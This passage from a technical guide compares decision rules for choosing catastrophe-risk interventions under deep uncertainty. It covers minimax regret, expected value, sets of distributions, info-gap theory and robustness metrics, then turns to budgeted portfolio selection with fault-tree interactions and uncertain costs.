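The "worst case" for an intervention can mean the parameter set where it reduces risk least or the set where the most risk remains. These can differ, because an intervention may achieve little in a set that has little risk to remove. Suppose the status quo probability of catastrophe is 100 in a million in set 1 and 10 in a million in the others. In set 1, the remaining probability is 70 in a million with A, 97 with B, 77 with C and 100 with D. Set 1 is therefore where the most risk remains under all four interventions, and A leaves the least risk there. An official who wants to prepare for the worst case probably means the set with the most remaining risk and would choose A, although the maximin rule applied to risk reductions gives B.

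Expected value and regret avoid the ambiguity because both depend only on differences between interventions within the same set, and the status quo probability cancels from those differences. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same problem in planning Britain's electricity supply. The cost of a national hydrogen network varies between scenarios but is irrelevant to how many power stations to build. It can still determine the choice if planners minimise the worst total cost, but has no effect if they minimise the worst regret.

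### How an unchosen option changes the choice

Minimax regret compares each intervention with the best one available, so the ranking depends on which others are on the list. Suppose D turns out to be illegal. D was not the minimax regret choice, but removing it lowers the best result in sets 2 to 4 from 9 to 3. A's largest regret then drops from 9 to 3, while C's stays at 7 because of set 1, so the choice switches from C to A.

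Adding an option can be just as disruptive. Let E be an intervention that removes 30 in a million in set 2 and nothing in the others. These are the largest regrets for three different lists:

| Options on the list | A | B | C | Added option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 27 | 7 | None | A |
| A, B, C, D | 9 | 27 | 7 | 30 | C |
| A, B, C, E | 29 | 27 | 28 | 30 | B |

Whoever controls the fourth place on the list can have any of the three original interventions chosen. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding one more option with suitable results. They warn that when firms propose the projects a planner chooses from, a firm could submit a project only to change the ranking of the others. National Grid, which operated Britain's electricity system until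 2024, used minimax regret (called "least worst regret") in deciding each year which network projects to start.

This violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the order of two options not depend on a third. Anderson and Zachary show that the failure goes well beyond the minimax rule. They consider rules that score options by a continuous function of their regrets, where higher regrets never improve the score. With at least three options, any such rule that satisfies independence must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

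Comparing options two at a time does not solve the problem, because the comparisons can form a cycle. If three interventions have results (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) in three parameter sets, then by minimax regret the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A committee that voted on pairs could choose any of them, depending on the order of the votes.

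### Two extreme scenarios

Anderson and Zachary's other main objection is that the results of both worst-case rules and minimax regret usually depend on a handful of scenarios. Planners like these rules because they don't require probabilities, which are hard to defend in public, but using them replaces arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of scenarios.

They prove this for decisions about continuous quantities. If a planner has to choose *n* numbers, and each scenario's costs have a suitably simple shape, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. National Grid's 2015 recommendation on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20 involved a single number, so at most two scenarios determined it. The analysis used 19 scenarios and set the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. Minimax regret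 gave 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios gave the same figure by themselves. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the result, provided that none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

When the options are separate projects instead of a quantity, more scenarios can affect the choice, but it is no more stable. In one of their examples, with three projects and five scenarios, leaving out any one scenario changes which projects the rule selects. The choice in the four-intervention table is just as sensitive, because without set 1, D has no regret in any remaining set and wins by a wide margin.

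### The defence of minimax regret

The economist Charles Manski defends the rule for decisions in which nobody can credibly put a probability distribution on the unknowns. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that pressure to give exact predictions often leads researchers to make assumptions they can't support. He thinks they should instead list every possibility consistent with the data and credible assumptions, and choose an action that does reasonably well across the list. He says that if each of two actions is better in some state of the world, the most anyone can claim is that the choice between them is reasonable, not that it is optimal.

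He prefers regret to the worst case because regret also takes account of what a cautious choice gives up. Suppose we know only that intervention X removes between 4 and 6 chances in a million and intervention Y between 3 and 20. The worst-case rule compares only the lower ends, so it favors X. But choosing X could mean removing 16 fewer chances in a million than Y would have, while choosing Y could mean removing at most 3 fewer than X, so minimax regret favors Y. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a review of models that link the climate and the economy, similarly finds the worst-case rule often too conservative and minimax regret less so. Minimax regret also did better in a small simulation by Anderson and Zachary, who drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost of the chosen option was 0.343 under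 the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret, compared with 0.325 for the best possible rule.

Regret is also useful when a study will come before the decision. Manski shows that, in a given state of the world, the regret of a rule for acting on the data is the probability that the data lead to the wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice. A conventional significance test controls the probability of error without accounting for the size of the loss.

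Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker form of independence, which its defenders can cite in response to the problem of added options. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) states it as an axiom: adding options that are never strictly the best in any state cannot change the order of the others. A fourth intervention with results (10, 2, 2, 2) would therefore leave the order of A, B and C unchanged. D changed the ranking because it was the best in three sets out of four, and a defender could reasonably say that D was relevant because it showed that 9 in a million was achievable where A, B and C achieved at most 3.

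This reply is persuasive if D is an option that the government could have bought, but not if D exists only on paper. For that case, Anderson and Zachary suggest *median regret*, which compares each option with the median result in a scenario instead of the best. In the example, minimax median regret selects C whether the list includes D, E or neither. Adding one extravagant option moves the median only slightly, but adding several could move it a long way.

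Manski responds to the problem of scenarios by arguing that the list of possibilities should come from research, not from a planner's imagination. That is good advice where there are data. But for many parameters of a catastrophe model, experts know least about the ends of the range, and those ends would determine the result. Expected value has part of the same problem, because the mean of a skewed distribution also depends on where its range ends, but it depends on the rest of the distribution too.

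Manski points out that a planner who can divide the money need not choose a single option. With two options, the minimax regret rule gives each a share proportional to the largest margin by which it could beat the other. A beats D by up to 30 and D beats A by up to 9, so A gets 30/39 of the money, or 77%, and D gets the rest. If the effects are proportional to spending, the mixture removes 23.1, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.1 in the four sets, which is better than C in each. C was a sensible choice only if the government had to spend all the money on one intervention.

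### The case for expected value

For a single decision, only the mean of an uncertain probability matters, as in the first section's example of a release probability of 0.02 or 0.18. The case for expected value is therefore stronger than the table suggests. If the four parameter sets deserve equal weights, A lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by 8 in a million and B lowers it by 3 in a million. A government that chooses B for its steadier results across the sets accepts an extra 5 in a million chance of catastrophe and gets little in return, because only one of the sets is true and nobody will experience the results under the others.

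Ordinary risk aversion is not a reason to prefer B either. Risk-averse people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Here the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and A makes catastrophe less likely. This assumes that the catastrophe would be equally bad in every set. Anyone who still prefers B must dislike not knowing the probabilities, an attitude decision theorists call *ambiguity aversion*.

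In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage listed axioms that a rational person's preferences should satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary conclude from this and later theorems that any rule that doesn't imply probabilities will sometimes break an axiom that looks reasonable. Supporters of minimax regret have found other axioms that lead to their rule, so the dispute becomes one about which axioms to accept. Manski adds that Savage's probabilities only summarise a person's choices mathematically. They need not correspond to anything in the world, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones a government ought to use.

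The practical objection to expected value is that the option it favors may depend on weights nobody can defend. Set 1 accounts for 94% of A's expected reduction. D would overtake A if set 1's weight fell from 25% to below about 22%, with the rest split equally among the other sets, and few expert panels could distinguish between those two weights.

Halpern and Leung make the same point with a delivery robot that has dropped a box of 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten have broken, and the customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue the delivery, go back for a new batch, or stop and check. Checking has the highest expected utility if each possibility has a probability of 0.5, but going back is best if the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 0.51, and continuing is best if it is 0.49. They argue that having no idea which possibility is true is very different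 from thinking the two equally likely.

Choosing by minimax regret is not equivalent to maximising expected value under equal weights, or any other weights. In the four-intervention table, C has the lowest maximum regret, but no assignment of probabilities to the four sets gives it the highest expected value. C has a higher expected value than D only if set 1 has a probability above 23.3%, and a higher expected value than A only if that probability is below 22.2%, even on the most favourable assumption about the other three sets.

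### Sets of distributions

An analyst can also use several distributions, which is a middle option between using one and using none. Suppose the experts can't agree on the weight of set 1 but all accept that it lies between 10% and 40%, with the remainder split equally among the other sets. The expected results change linearly with this weight, so the analyst only has to calculate them at 10% and 40%.

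| Intervention | Expected reduction, set 1 at 10% | Expected reduction, set 1 at 40% | Expected regret, set 1 at 10% | Expected regret, set 1 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| C | 4.1 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

*Maxmin expected utility* finds each intervention's lowest expected result under any distribution in the set and selects the intervention for which this is highest, here D with 5.4. *Minimax expected regret* finds each intervention's highest expected regret and selects the intervention for which this is lowest, here C with 7.0. If the set contains just one distribution, both rules select the intervention with the highest expected value. If it contains every possible distribution, they become the plain worst-case rule and plain minimax regret, respectively.

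The width of the set now matters as much as the rule. If the experts could rule out weights below 20%, A's highest expected regret would fall to 6.7 and A would replace C. Anderson and Zachary recommend building such sets from comparisons people can make without giving numbers, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than the central scenario it is based on. The decision then depends on more scenarios than under a pure minimax rule.

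Halpern and Leung note that how minimax expected regret ranks two options depends on which others are available, whereas maxmin expected utility's ranking does not. But minimax expected regret satisfies a condition that maxmin expected utility can violate. If a decision maker prefers one option to another, they should still prefer it when a coin toss determines whether some third option replaces their choice. Minimax expected regret preserves this preference as long as the coin toss applies to every option on the list.

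A set of distributions also has a sharp cutoff: a distribution that puts 10% on set 1 counts fully, while one that puts 9.9% on it doesn't count at all. Halpern and Leung soften this by giving each distribution its own weight between 0 and 1, with at least one at 1. Their *weighted regret* rule multiplies each expected regret by the weight of its distribution before looking for the highest. Suppose we consider only the two end distributions. If the 10% distribution gets a weight of 0.5 and the 40% distribution a weight of 1, the highest weighted regrets are 5.0 for A, 14.4 for B, 7.0 for C and 12.0 for D, so A wins. If the weights are swapped, D wins with 6.0.

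The rule never adds the weighted regrets together, so the weights are not second-order probabilities. Their main advantage is that they can respond to evidence. Suppose a passer-by tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. They would be intact 90% of the time if one cupcake were broken and about 35% of the time if ten were. If the robot only updates each distribution separately, it keeps both and still treats them equally. With Halpern and Leung's method, the weight of the ten-cupcake distribution falls from 1 to 0.35 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.39. As evidence accumulates, the weights of the wrong distributions shrink towards zero and the rule approaches expected value. This works only if the process producing the evidence stays the same. Near misses from the 1960s, for instance, may come from a different process than near misses today.

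*Robust Bayesian analysis* extends the idea to disagreement about values. *New paper out on decision making* (2021), which announces a *Risk Analysis* article on the method, describes it as placing bounds on both the probability distributions and the utility functions. The parties might disagree, for instance, about whether a pandemic that kills a billion people is ten times or a hundred times as bad as one that kills 100 million. The analyst can then look for options that are beaten by some other option under every combination of beliefs and values within the bounds. In the table above, B is out because all three rivals have a higher expected reduction at both ends. C is out because it is never the best option, since D does better below a weight of about 22% and A does better above it. The experts are left with A and D, and they know that the choice between the two depends on their disagreement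 about set 1.

### Info-gap theory

*Info-gap theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, and measures how wrong the guess could be before an option fails. Let *ũ* be the best guess at the unknown parameters. For each number *α* from zero upward, let *U*(*α*, *ũ*) be the set of all values within a distance *α* of the guess, measured in some agreed way. These sets nest inside each other like the rings of a target. If *r*(*i*, *u*) is the result of intervention *i* when the true values are *u*, and *t* is the minimum acceptable result, then

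robustness of *i* = the largest *α* for which *r*(*i*, *u*) ≥ *t* for every *u* in *U*(*α*, *ũ*).

The analyst chooses the intervention with the largest robustness. No probabilities are involved, and nobody has to say how large the error could be.

For example, suppose intervention X removes 10 chances in a million if the guess is right, and its worst possible result falls by 2 for every 10% error in the guess. Intervention Y removes 6, and its worst possible result falls by 0.5 for every 10% error. If the government needs a reduction of at least 4, X meets that target for errors up to 30% and Y for errors up to 40%, so Y is more robust. If it needs at least 5, the limits are 25% for X and 20% for Y, so X is more robust.

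Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, uses this kind of reversal to show that info-gap theory differs from the worst-case rule. Suppose the government thinks that errors of up to 40% are possible. The worst result is then 2 for X and 4 for Y, so the worst-case rule selects Y. But if the government needs a result of at least 5, neither intervention can guarantee it, and info-gap theory selects X because X achieves it over a wider range of errors.

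The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's most persistent critic, calls its measure of robustness a reinvention of the "radius of stability", a well-known measure of local robustness, in *Response to Burgman and Regan* (2014). The theory is meant for cases in which the guess may be wildly wrong and no value is known to be more likely than another. In such cases, he argues, there is no reason to search outward from the guess and ignore what happens farther away. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 12* (2009) gives an example in which the theory ranks an option that fails over most of the possible values above one that succeeds over most of them.

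Suppose, for example, that a parameter could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the best guess is 50. One intervention gives an acceptable result only between 40 and 60, and another gives one everywhere except between 55 and 58. The first has a robustness of 10 and the second has a robustness of 5. Info-gap theory therefore selects the first, even though it fails over 80% of the range and the second fails over 3%.

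Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't local, because the family of sets usually expands without limit. He adds that the method doesn't assume the guess is correct and only measures how wrong it can be. Although the analyst sets no limit on the error in advance, the calculation for each intervention stops at the nearest failure, so what happens beyond that point never affects the score. In the example, the scores would stay at 10 and 5 even if the sets grew forever.

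His other argument, which is better, cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change that increases an option's robustness also increases its probability of success. An analyst who relies on these theorems has to check that the conditions hold. Some users of the method have tried to justify it by adding an assumption. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29* (2011), also by Sniedovich, quotes a 2009 paper by Hall and Harvey that assumes values become less likely the farther they are from the estimate. That assumption gives a reason to search around the estimate, but it is a claim about likelihoods, which the theory was supposed to do without.

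The result also depends on how the analyst measures distance, because a different scale can change which intervention fails first. A 10% error changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.05 but a probability of 0.001 by only 0.0001. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich (2011) quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 27*, complains that much of the literature chooses a measure without discussing the choice. An analyst who already has thousands of sampled parameter sets can avoid much of the dispute by counting the sets in which each intervention meets the threshold. This is the satisficing criterion, which covers the whole range but reintroduces the sampling weights.

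### What comparisons of the criteria found

Most of the comparative research comes from water management and climate policy. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, offer a general account of why criteria disagree. They break each one into three steps. The analyst first converts the results, for instance into regrets or into passes and fails, then selects which scenarios to count, and finally combines the selected values into one number. The six criteria used here all fit this description:

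| Criterion | Results converted to | Scenarios counted | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Left as they are | All | Mean |
| Share best | Best or not | All | Mean |
| Worst case | Left as they are | The worst one | Nothing to combine |
| Minimax regret | Regret | The worst one | Nothing to combine |
| Satisficing | Pass or fail | All | Mean |
| Mean of worst tail | Left as they are | The worst fraction | Mean |

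This scheme makes it easier to see what two people disagree about. Someone who prefers the worst case to expected value is more averse to risk and also counts different scenarios. Someone who prefers minimax regret to the worst case may be equally cautious but wants to compare options with each other instead of judging them by their absolute results. The scheme also suggests intermediate criteria. McPhail and colleagues list one that uses the 90th percentile of an option's regrets instead of the largest, so that a single extreme scenario can't determine an option's score.

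Three test cases supported their explanation of when rankings agree: water supply for Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine. Part of the explanation needs no case study. If one intervention is at least as good as another in every parameter set, none of the six criteria can rank it lower, so the criteria can disagree about two interventions only if each is better in at least one parameter set.

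That may be why the earlier comparisons that McPhail and colleagues review reached such different conclusions. Lempert and Collins found in 2007 that expected utility, a precautionary approach and a regret-based approach gave similar results. In 2015 Herman and colleagues compared two criteria based on regret with two based on satisficing and found that the choice of criterion could greatly affect the decision, although the two regret criteria tended to agree. In another comparison, info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making, a broader process for finding where a plan fails, gave similar but not identical recommendations for cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

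Some studies recommend using several criteria at once. *How robust is a robust policy* (2016) finds it especially informative to report the average result and the spread around it separately. This avoids the mistake of simply rewarding low variance. A criterion that did so would choose an intervention that removes 3 chances in a million in every set over one that removes 3, 4, 5 and 30 across four sets, even though the second is never worse.

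The choice of parameter sets can matter as well as the choice of criterion. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) examines this question. An analyst who reports three criteria calculated from one narrow collection of sets has tested whether the result depends on the criterion, but not whether it depends on the sets chosen.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

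Expected value is the natural choice when the parties accept the weights, or when any weights they would accept lead to the same intervention. The case for it is especially strong when there is one catastrophe with an agreed threshold, because the mean risk reduction is then the amount by which the intervention lowers the overall probability of catastrophe. Anyone who chooses an intervention with a smaller mean reduction in that case accepts a higher probability of catastrophe by their own estimates.

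If the experts can defend only upper and lower limits, the analyst has to use the worst case, minimax regret or one of the rules for sets of distributions. Minimax regret usually makes more sense for risk reductions, since the worst case may be a parameter set with hardly any risk to remove. It also suits an official who will have to explain later why the government didn't buy something else. But the list of options must be settled first, preferably by someone with no stake in the result. Where competing firms or agencies can add their own proposals, it is safer to use a rule that scores each option by its own results, such as expected value, the worst case or the mean of the worst tail.

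Satisficing suits a decision with a real threshold, such as a regulator's limit on the probability of an accident. Without one, the analyst has to invent a threshold, and that choice often determines which intervention wins. The mean of the worst tail suits decision makers who trust their weights but want protection against an intervention that achieves almost nothing in many plausible cases. If they fear a world in which the catastrophe is likely, they should apply it to the remaining risk instead. Share best is more useful as a description than as a rule, because it measures how often the recommended intervention would be the right one but not the sizes of the gains and losses.

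Decision makers should fix the criterion, along with any threshold or tail it uses, before they see the results. An analyst who chose the criterion afterwards could justify buying any of the four interventions in the table.

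## Choosing several interventions under a budget

The criteria described so far score one intervention at a time, but a government can often afford several. Ranking the interventions by cost-effectiveness and buying from the top until the money runs out doesn't always give the best set. Suppose the budget is 10. Intervention X costs 6 and removes 12 chances in a million, while Y and Z cost 5 each and remove 9 each. X has the best ratio, 2.0 against 1.8, but buying it leaves only 4, which isn't enough for either of the others. Y and Z together use the whole budget and remove 18.

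### The knapsack problem and the greedy rule

Mathematicians call this the *knapsack problem*, after a traveller deciding what to pack. Let *r* be each intervention's risk reduction, *c* its cost and *B* the budget, and let *z* be 1 if the government buys the intervention and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise *r*₁*z*₁ + … + *r*ₙ*z*ₙ, subject to *c*₁*z*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*z*ₙ ≤ *B*.

Baum and Barrett start from this problem when choosing among measures against global catastrophes. Barrett thinks it unwise to insist on a perfect solution, because there may be too many risks, interventions and combinations to analyse. He suggests that the decision maker instead buy the most cost-effective intervention (or combination) first, then the next, and continue until the budget runs out or the risk reaches a target. This is called a *greedy* rule.

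The greedy rule would give the best possible result if the government could buy part of an intervention. It would work down the list to the first intervention that no longer fits whole, then spend the remaining money on a fraction of it. *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities* (Toppila and Salo, 2016) calls this intervention the "critical item". In the example, buying that fraction would bring the total to 12 + (4/5 × 9) = 19.2. No affordable set of whole interventions can do better, so the greedy result of 12 is at most 7.2 below the best. This maximum gap is the unspent money multiplied by the critical item's ratio.

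The rule therefore works well when every intervention is small compared with the budget. If none costs more than 1% of the budget, the greedy set removes at least 99% as much risk as the best set. The rule can fail badly with large interventions. Suppose the budget is 10, one intervention costs 1 and removes 3 units of risk, and another costs 10 and removes 20. A government following the rule buys the first and can't afford the second. It can guard against this by comparing the greedy set with the best single intervention it can afford. The better of the two always removes at least half as much risk as the best set.

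A poor choice also does less harm in a series of decisions than in a single one if unspent money carries over. If another 10 arrives next year, a government that bought X now could buy both Y and Z then. It would end up with all three interventions either way, and starting with X would only mean less protection in the first year.

### Interventions that overlap or reinforce each other

So far we have added the risk reductions together. That doesn't work in the pandemic case, where the whole risk is 1,000 chances in a million and the three interventions would separately remove 300, 500 and 400, a total of 1,200. Together they leave 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% of the risk, so they remove 790 chances in a million.

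When a catastrophe requires two independent safeguards to both fail (an AND gate), improving both reduces the risk by less than the sum of the reductions from improving each alone. Suppose each safeguard fails with probability 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.25. Halving one failure probability lowers that chance by 0.125, but halving both lowers it by only 0.1875, less than twice as much. The second improvement adds less because it helps only when the first safeguard fails, which now happens less often.

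An OR gate has the opposite effect. If either of two independent failures can cause a catastrophe, and each has probability 0.9, the chance of catastrophe is 0.99. Halving one probability lowers this chance by only 0.045, because the other failure will probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Halving both lowers it by 0.2925, more than three times the sum of the separate reductions.

In each case, the combined effect differs from the simple sum by the product of the two cuts. This product is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the AND gate, where it is subtracted from the sum, and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 for the OR gate, where it is added.

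Reinforcement nearly disappears when the events are rare. If each of two routes has a probability of 0.01, halving both removes only 0.25% more risk than the sum of the separate reductions, so the analyst can simply add those reductions. Overlap remains however small the probabilities are. Halving the failure probabilities of two independent safeguards always removes 75% of the risk, whereas adding the separate reductions would give 100%.

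Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people allow for reinforcement in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. Humanity's chance of surviving several independent catastrophes is the product of its chances of surviving each. If those chances are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% makes overall survival 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The study's 2,072 participants gave too little money to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the difference is modest when every survival probability is above 90%. At 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. Most estimates of catastrophic risk imply a survival probability of at least 90%, so overlap will usually matter more than reinforcement.

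If each intervention cuts a different factor of a single product, as in the pandemic case, taking logarithms turns the choice back into an ordinary knapsack problem. An intervention that cuts its factor by a fraction *e* gets a score of −ln(1 − *e*), and these scores can be added. Laboratory safety scores 0.36, surveillance 0.69 and the vaccine reserve 0.51. With a budget of $1,500 million, the greedy rule selects laboratory safety and surveillance for $700 million, which leaves too little for the reserve. That pair reduces the risk by 650 in a million, whereas surveillance and the reserve would use the whole budget and reduce it by 700 in a million.

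No such trick works for trees that mix the two gates. Suppose a catastrophe can happen by either of two routes, each guarded by two safeguards that independently fail half the time. The chance that both safeguards fail on at least one route is 0.4375. Making any one safeguard perfect closes its route and lowers the chance to 0.25, so all four rank equally. Making both safeguards on the same route perfect still leaves the chance at 0.25, but making one perfect on each route eliminates the risk. Toppila and Salo use a similar system to show why a ranking of single components can't identify the best set. In a set of workshop slides, Mancuso (2017) raises the same concern about safety engineering, where experts often choose actions from such rankings and consider costs only afterwards.

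Recomputing the ranking after each purchase solves this example, because the analyst would then put the second perfect safeguard on the other route. It doesn't help when interventions reinforce each other. In the OR example with two probabilities of 0.9, suppose a third intervention at the same price cuts the whole risk by 10%, or 0.099. With money for two interventions, the greedy rule selects this one first and then halves one of the probabilities, which removes about 0.14 in total. Halving both probabilities would have removed 0.29.

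Interventions can also interact without any gate between them. Suppose two training programmes each prevent half of all laboratory accidents. Together they could prevent anywhere from half of the accidents to all of them, depending on how much their effects overlap. The tree doesn't show the overlap, so the analyst has to ask experts about the combined effect. Interventions against different catastrophes can interact too. In Barrett's asteroid example, the food stockpile removes on average half of the risk from visible objects. If the effects of the stockpile and tracking multiply, tracking has half as much risk left to remove once the stockpile is in place, and its cost-effectiveness falls from 0.039 to 0.019. Baum and Barrett note that a measure against one catastrophe can also make another more likely, and they recommend assessing whole "suites of actions".

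### Scoring whole portfolios

A *portfolio* is a set of interventions bought together. When interventions interact, the analyst should apply the sampling procedure to portfolios:

1. List the possible portfolios, leaving out impossible combinations such as two rival designs for the same laboratory.
2. In each parameter set, apply all of a portfolio's interventions to the tree at once and compute the probability of catastrophe.
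3. Subtract the result from the status quo probability, and add up the costs.
4. Apply the robustness criterion to the affordable portfolios as if each were a single intervention.

Analysts have to combine interventions into sets before applying the decision criterion, because the two interventions with the lowest individual regret may not form the pair with the lowest regret. Elga and colleagues similarly favour asking decision makers to compare complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of one intervention at a time.

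Comparing every portfolio is difficult because the number of portfolios doubles with each additional intervention. Ten interventions give 1,024 portfolios, and twenty give more than a million. With 10,000 parameter sets, twenty interventions would require over ten billion evaluations of the tree. The analyst can save some work by skipping any portfolio that leaves enough money for another useful intervention.

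### Core, exterior and borderline interventions

One portfolio *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every parameter set and better in at least one. Anyone who accepts the ranges has no reason to choose a portfolio that an affordable one dominates. *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) develops *robust portfolio modelling*, a method for choosing projects from incomplete information, based on the portfolios that remain. *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation* (Liesiö, 2008) defines a project's *core index* as the share of undominated portfolios that include it. *Core* projects are in all of them and are safe to buy, *exterior* projects are in none and are safe to reject, and *borderline* projects are in some.

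In the pandemic case, with the original single cost estimates and a budget of $1,500 million, the government can afford any two of the three interventions. Under the experts' ranges for the effects, each intervention's range overlaps with both of the others', so no pair dominates another and all three interventions are borderline. A fourth intervention, international inspections, would cost $900 million and cut releases by 5 to 8%. It is exterior. The government could afford it with either laboratory safety or surveillance, but laboratory safety and surveillance together would do better than either pair.

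Suppose the experts then narrow their range for laboratory safety from 10–50% to 10–25%. Surveillance cuts its own factor by at least 25%, so surveillance with the reserve now dominates laboratory safety with the reserve. Both remaining pairs include surveillance, so it becomes core. The government can buy it while the experts are still arguing about the other two interventions. As with single interventions, the analyst has to compare the pairs within each parameter set, because their overall ranges overlap.

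Toppila and Salo applied the approach to a fault tree for a nuclear plant's cooling system. The tree has 31 failure events with uncertain probabilities, and each improvement makes one event impossible. They counted the undominated portfolios for different numbers of improvements, then repeated the analysis with the ranges cut to half their width:

| Improvements allowed | Possible portfolios | Undominated, full ranges | Undominated, halved ranges |
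|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 465 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,495 | 21 | 5 |
| 4 | 31,465 | 58 | 7 |
| 5 | 169,911 | 133 | 8 |

With a budget for five improvements and the full ranges, one improvement was core, fourteen were borderline and the other sixteen were exterior. A standard ranking of single events gave the same five candidates whatever the budget, so it left out ten that could belong in a good portfolio. It also couldn't show that one of its five belonged in every undominated portfolio once the budget allowed three improvements.

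The computation for six improvements took too long with the ranges at full width. Limiting the choice to events 1 to 10 made it manageable but excluded event 11, which was the fourth to become core as the budget grew in the analysis with halved ranges. Larger problems need approximations, such as the one Mild, Liesiö and Salo used at the Finnish Road Administration, where the annual maintenance programme often contains tens of projects chosen from hundreds (*Supporting Infrastructure Maintenance Project Selection with Robust Portfolio Modelling*).

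The core index counts portfolios without weighting them by probability, so an index of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that buying the project is right. Near-duplicates can distort the index, as they do share best. For example, two almost identical surveillance programmes may both be borderline even though the government should certainly buy one of them. Wide ranges can also leave many candidates, because dominance doesn't eliminate a portfolio that is best only for one extreme combination of values.

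### Costs that can break the budget

When costs are uncertain, a portfolio that fits the budget on average may still exceed it, and cost-effectiveness ratios don't show this risk. Suppose Y and Z are each equally likely to cost 4 or 6. Their average total is 10, but if the costs are independent, the total is 12 a quarter of the time. If the costs rise and fall together because both depend on the same construction wages, the total is 12 half of the time.

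A strict rule accepts only portfolios that are affordable in every parameter set. It would reject Y and Z together and buy X, which removes 12. The rule is safe but may give up a lot. The alternative is to model what happens after an overrun:

| If the total is 12 | Mean reduction, independent costs | Mean reduction, costs rise together |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two gets finished | 15.75 | 13.5 |
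| Neither gets finished | 13.5 | 9 |

Y and Z are still better than X on average in three of the four cases. X is better only if the costs rise together and an overrun stops both projects. A government that can finish one project before starting the other can therefore accept more cost uncertainty than a government that must commit to both at once.

The budget may also be uncertain. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2008) extended their method to uncertain costs in *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies*, and the extended method can show which projects are core at each budget level. An intervention can drop out of the best portfolio as the budget grows. With the original fixed costs, X is in the best portfolio for budgets from 6 to 9, drops out at 10 when Y and Z become affordable together, and returns at 11 alongside one of them. A government that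 expects its budget to rise from 10 to 11 should know this before signing contracts for both Y and Z.

### Spreading the money

People often divide money among several interventions because they don't know which one will work. Whether this is wise depends on the criterion and on how the interventions fit together. Suppose P mainly prevents accidental releases and Q mainly prevents deliberate ones. Both are divisible, and the experts don't know which kind of release is the greater danger. Reductions are in chances per million:

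| Spending | If accidents dominate | If deliberate release dominates | Largest regret | Expected reduction at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on P | 20 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| All on Q | 4 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 62% on P, 38% on Q | 13.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 9.8 |

Splitting the money lowers the largest regret from 10 to 6.2, but it also lowers the expected reduction by 1.2. When effects are proportional to spending and add up, a split can never have a higher expected value than the best single option, because its expected value is a weighted average of the single options' expected values.

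The expected risk reduction lost by hedging depends on the evidence. If the chance that accidents dominate were 38%, P and Q would have the same expected value and the split would lose nothing. At 90%, it would lose 5.2 chances in a million. Minimax regret recommends the same split in both cases because it ignores these probabilities. Even a rough judgement of them may be enough to avoid a hedge that loses much of the expected reduction. Liesiö and Salo's *Scenario-based portfolio selection of investment projects with incomplete probability and utility information* develops a method that can use statements such as "accidents are more likely to dominate than deliberate release". Anyone who accepts that statement and wants the largest expected reduction should put everything into P.

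Spreading money lowers the largest regret only if the interventions do well in different circumstances. Splitting P's share between two programmes that both assume accidents dominate would not protect against that assumption being wrong. Liesiö distinguishes uncertainties that affect a single project from those that affect many, such as market growth, and recommends managing the shared ones by choosing projects that respond to them differently. A list that scores each intervention separately can't show which ones share an assumption. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that when risk reductions are uncertain and correlated, buying from the top of such a list is inconsistent with choosing the subset that maximises expected utility.

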